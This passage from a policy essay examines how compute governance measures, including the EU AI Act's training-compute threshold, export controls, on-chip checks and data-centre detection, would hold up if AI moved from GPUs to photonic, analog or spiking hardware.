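Model weights in storage are less vulnerable to quantum computers because operators normally encrypt them with AES, which uses a shared secret key and has no hidden period for Shor's algorithm to find. Grover's search would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key, which would take about 10²² years at a billion steps a second. The weak points are the key exchange and the attestation used to decide who receives the key.

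A chip could also attest with a shared secret instead of a signature, using only hashes. But the verifier would need a copy of each chip's secret and could impersonate the chip, so rival governments could hardly use this method to check on each other.

Governments would also still have the evidence that doesn't come from chips. Ansari rates cloud billing records and coarse monitoring of power use as deployable today, and a regulator can count chips during an inspection. For example, a forged report that places 10,000 GPUs in a Singapore building would be hard to defend if the building draws no power.

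## Would compute governance survive a move away from GPUs?

Power meters and inspections don't depend on a chip's cryptography, and most would also work regardless of the physics the chip uses to compute. Other parts of compute governance assume that AI runs on GPUs or similar chips.

### Four properties, three kinds of machine

Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on four properties of compute. It is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated because few firms can make the best chips.

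The same paper discusses alternative hardware in a footnote, which described optical computing in 2024 as mostly speculative. Photonic processors have since run standard neural networks, but the footnote's main argument, that better hardware would not remove the need for computing power, still holds. Whether that computing power could still be governed would depend on the type of hardware.

Most of the possible moves away from GPUs fall into three cases. A photonic or analog core could replace the matrix circuits inside an otherwise normal GPU system. A country could build separate AI chips in old factories, using analog flash or a design like NorthPole. Or AI could move to machines that do no countable operations, such as spiking or noise-based chips.

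| Property | New core in a GPU system | Separate chip from an old factory | No countable operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | yes | yes at large scale, unless the chip is far more efficient than a GPU | not at today's sizes |
| Excludable | yes | by the chip's owner, but hardly by a foreign government | depends on who makes it |
| Quantifiable | mostly, with disputes about precision | mostly, with disputes about precision | chips yes, operations no |
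| Concentrated supply | yes | no | depends on the design |

Replacing the GPU core with a new kind of core would change little for compute governance, because the rest of the system would still come from the same few suppliers. Spiking and noise-based machines are the hardest to measure, but they are also the furthest from being relevant to it. Intel's Hala Point, a spiking machine, draws at most 2,600 watts, so it would take about 3,800 of them to use as much power as a 10-megawatt data centre.

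### Counting training operations

The EU AI Act uses an operation count to decide which developers face its strictest duties for general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 was below this threshold, at 6.3 × 10²⁴.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate the count and accepts an error of up to 30%. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed the chips reach. At 40% of peak, 10,000 H100s would pass the threshold in about a month. For a large transformer, the developer can instead use the rule of thumb from the first section, 6 × weights × tokens.

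The formula for counting training operations does not depend on the hardware, so the EU threshold would survive a move away from GPUs much better than a limit on chip speed would. Llama 3 would have the same count whether it had been trained on GPUs or on optical processors.

A developer might still object that analog chips do no floating-point operations. The Act defines these as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, and neither the brightness of a beam nor the current in a crossbar is a floating-point number. A regulator could reply that floating-point numbers go into the analog core and come out again. The US reporting rule of 2023, since revoked, was slightly broader and counted "integer or floating-point operations", according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025).

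Spiking neurons are a harder problem because the operation count depends on how the regulator describes the work. The example neuron in the section on brain-inspired chips has 1,000 inputs and runs for four time steps. An ordinary neuron with 1,000 inputs does 1,000 MACs, or 2,000 FLOPs. With 5% of its inputs active at each step, the spiking neuron does 200 additions, and if those use whole numbers it does no floating-point operations at all. A regulator could therefore count 2,000, 200 or 0 operations for the same neuron. The number of additions also varies with the data, so a developer can't calculate it before training.

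Similar disagreements can arise with digital chips. BitNet is a type of language model that replaces most of its multiplications with much simpler one-bit operations. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, suggests that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. A run of 10²⁵ operations would then count as about 2.6 × 10²³.

The figure of 0.16 is based on energy use rather than the number of operations. By the study's figures, a 16-bit multiplication and addition together use 7.66 pJ, while BitNet's versions use 0.20 pJ. But BitNet still does one multiplication and one addition, and the European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. If BitNet's operations count at all, the study's method and the Commission's give totals that differ by a factor of 38. The energy figures are also for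 inference, so the saving in training would probably be smaller.

For now, the best-known spiking language models derive from models whose training computation can be counted. SpikingBrain started from an ordinary model trained on GPUs, and the guidelines require developers to include the computation used to produce any weights they build on. However, the guidelines exempt the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one. A developer could use that exemption to train a spiking model with a small official compute count.

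Chips that keep learning after deployment create a different gap. The guidelines define training compute as computation that improves a model before deployment, so learning that continues on a customer's device would not count toward the total.

### Export controls and on-chip checks

Export controls depend more on the concentrated supply chain than on chips' arithmetic performance. They can still reach a photonic processor that needs HBM and an advanced digital chip, even if officials underrate its speed, because its maker has to buy those parts. A country that can make the whole chip itself doesn't need an export licence. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories making chips below 14 nm in 2023, and many more can make older ones.

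Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, study how an international AI agreement could be enforced. They consider it feasible today to track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, because so few firms make the essential parts. They expect control over factories to weaken if simpler chips become good enough, since a government could then hide a factory. Analog and digital in-memory chips made on 12 nm or older processes could cause this, but nobody yet makes them in large enough numbers to matter.

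Most proposed on-chip checks would work on any machine with a digital control chip. A location check or a licence needs only a key and a circuit that handles signatures, however the machine multiplies. Counting operations is harder because counters like the H100's register digital operations, so in a photonic processor they would miss the operations performed with light.

A cooperative designer could solve this problem by counting passes. A 128 × 128 optical core does 16,384 MACs per pass, so a counter on its data converters would give the total number of MACs. A spiking chip could count its spikes, but regulators have no agreed way to convert spike counts into a training threshold.

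Ansari also describes a design in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. In principle, the enclosure could go around a photonic chip too. But Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms doesn't systematically cover optical, neuromorphic or quantum hardware, and the enclosure itself still needs research.

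The larger obstacle is that the manufacturer has to install the check. The United States can put pressure on Nvidia and TSMC, but has little influence over a Chinese company using a Chinese foundry. A chip that avoids export controls would therefore probably lack on-chip checks as well.

### Finding the machines

The main sign of a data centre is its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that look out of place on a small building. A data centre a tenth that size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one a hundredth the size fits in a 12-metre container.

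The same reasoning applies to a machine that does the work of 10,000 H100s on less power.

| Energy efficiency of the whole machine, compared with an H100 system | Power needed | Chance of detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 10 megawatts | good |
| 10 times | 1 megawatt | poor |
| 100 times | 100 kilowatts | close to none |

The 10-megawatt boundary is uncertain because it rests largely on one satellite-image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the few below it. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that intelligence agencies may do better, and that a government trying to hide a site could make detection harder even above 10 megawatts.

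More efficient arithmetic alone would do little to hide a data centre. As an earlier section calculated, a matrix core 100 times as efficient might make a whole data centre about 1.4 times as efficient, cutting its power use from 10 megawatts to about 7. If GPUs keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, they will be ten times as efficient in about seven years, so a cluster with a fixed amount of computing power will get harder to find even if no alternative succeeds.

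The largest systems should stay visible for longer. The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year, while chips have become 40% more efficient each year, so the energy used by a leading training run has grown up to 3.6-fold a year. If that continued, a machine 100 times as efficient as a GPU would offset less than four years of growth.

Sastry and colleagues note that any given level of capability takes less computing power each year, while the most capable models at any time take more. Monitoring power use could therefore still reveal who is training the largest models, but not who has matched the largest models of a few years ago. How much this matters depends on whether those older models are already dangerous.

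Inside a known data centre, officials also need to tell AI training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers have done this with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory traffic. An in-memory chip barely reads from outside memory while it multiplies, so the memory traffic signal would be missing. Officials would have to retrain the classifiers on the new machines, and might not have access to any. Inspections, building permits and whistleblowers don't depend on the type of chip.

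### Do controls speed up the alternatives?

Hardware controls might encourage the development of computers they don't cover. The policy researcher Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any further controls, such as on-chip checks, would give rival countries more reason to build their own computing ecosystem. He thinks such an ecosystem is inevitable, and that compute governance will stop working as a foreign policy tool once it exists.

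Ball's evidence is about China's investment in conventional chips, so it only weakly supports the idea that controls will lead to optical or neuromorphic ones. US rules pushed Lightelligence towards Chinese foundries and probably helped Chinese quantum suppliers, which fits the idea to some extent, but Chinese sales of optical computing are still tiny.

A chip that made AI ten times cheaper would be worth a fortune even without controls, so the incentive to invent one already exists. Controls probably have more effect on the incentive to develop chips that are worse than GPUs, because nobody would buy those chips if Nvidia's best products were freely available.

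Ball accepts that the existing export controls have worked reasonably well and may have done more good than harm. In a game-theory model that Ansari cites, very strict controls sped up a rival's innovation and very lax ones let the rival evade them, which suggests a middle course. On-chip checks carry a particular risk because each new one makes unmonitored chips more attractive. A GPU that a foreign government can switch off is worth less to the buyer than an equally fast one that it can't.

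### Replacing the operation count

Kashif and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds don't apply to neuromorphic systems and that regulators need new measures. They propose that makers of AI chips for small devices publish the energy their chips use per output on a standard benchmark. They cite a result in which Loihi 2 used about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for a GPU.

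Energy per output is useful to buyers but a poor guide to risk. By these figures, Loihi 2 is 4,000 to 12,000 times as efficient as the GPU, but a digit-recognition model is harmless on either chip. Low energy per output could mean that the model is small or that the hardware is very efficient, and only efficient hardware would concern a regulator.

Their main example also does little to show that operation counts fail. They present IBM's NorthPole as about 73 times as energy-efficient as an H100, an advantage that FLOPs don't capture. But NorthPole does ordinary 4-bit multiply-accumulate operations, which officials can count. The test also compared 16 NorthPole cards handling 28 requests at once with a single H100 handling one, and running one request at a time is about the worst case for a GPU.

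Their other proposal, a weight-change ratio, would help regulators detect changes to a model, which operation counts were not meant to do. The ratio is the share of a chip's weights that changed in a given period. If 500 of a million weights changed, the ratio is 0.05%. A low, steady value suggests that the model is still close to the one a regulator approved, while a jump could mean new learning or tampering. The ratio would suit a medical device that keeps learning, though it doesn't show how large the changes were or what they did.

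Total energy is a more promising substitute for counting operations in training, because a meter could measure it on any machine. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024), which lists what officials must consider when they designate a model individually, already lets them judge training compute by estimated cost, time or energy use instead of operations.

A fixed energy threshold allows more computation as hardware becomes more efficient. A run of 10²⁵ operations that kept 10,000 H100s busy for a month, at 10 megawatts, would use about 7 million kilowatt-hours. A machine ten times as efficient could do 10²⁶ operations on the same electricity. Cost thresholds have the same weakness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a vetoed state bill that would have set a threshold of $100 million in training cost.

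Measured performance would be a better basis for export controls. An official could run a standard model on the chip and record its speed at a set accuracy, without having to decide whether operations done with light or spikes count as arithmetic. However, the test wouldn't work on a chip that needs its own models. A maker could also submit a chip with slow software and release faster software after approval.

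For AI models, the equivalent is a test of what the model can do, which the AI Act also allows as a basis for regulation. The drawback is that a regulator can test a model only once it exists, but can count planned operations before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends operation counts partly for this reason, and adds that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss unknown kinds of failure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* finds no scientific consensus on compute thresholds, and suggests that combining compute with test results might work better than using either alone. A regulator could use operation counts for machines where they are meaningful and tests for other machines.

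Ball would regulate companies instead of models. Developers now update their models almost weekly, and a model that never stopped learning would be even harder to define, but the company behind it would still be there to regulate. Such rules would apply whatever hardware the company used. They would work best while a few large, known firms build the leading models, and wouldn't reach a foreign government's programme or a new developer that relied on cheap hardware to enter the field.

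Regular revision would help all of these measures. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation. That wouldn't help with a machine whose official count of floating-point operations is zero, but the Commission can use the same power to add other benchmarks and indicators.

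### Which levers would fail first

Operation counters on chips would fail first, because today's designs would miss most of the work done on a new type of core. They are also the easiest to fix, if the manufacturer cooperates. Export controls would still work if chips used a new type of core, but not if many countries could make a competitive chip in old factories. In that case, licences and location checks would probably fail too.

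Training compute thresholds should last longer, since the formula for estimating compute works for any transformer on any hardware. They would fail if leading developers moved to spiking or noise-based models that were not derived from any GPU-trained model, though EU officials could still use energy, cost or tests instead. Rules for companies and the monitoring of very large sites should last longest because they depend least on the type of chip.

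Koopmanschap and Barten seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since they expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites. They assume that the hardware stays the same while the computing power needed for a dangerous model shrinks. A large gain in hardware efficiency would have the same effect. If whole systems became 10 to 100 times as efficient as GPUs, finding hidden sites would go from one of the last measures to fail to one of the first. No alternative machine has yet come close to such a gain on a large language model while serving many users.
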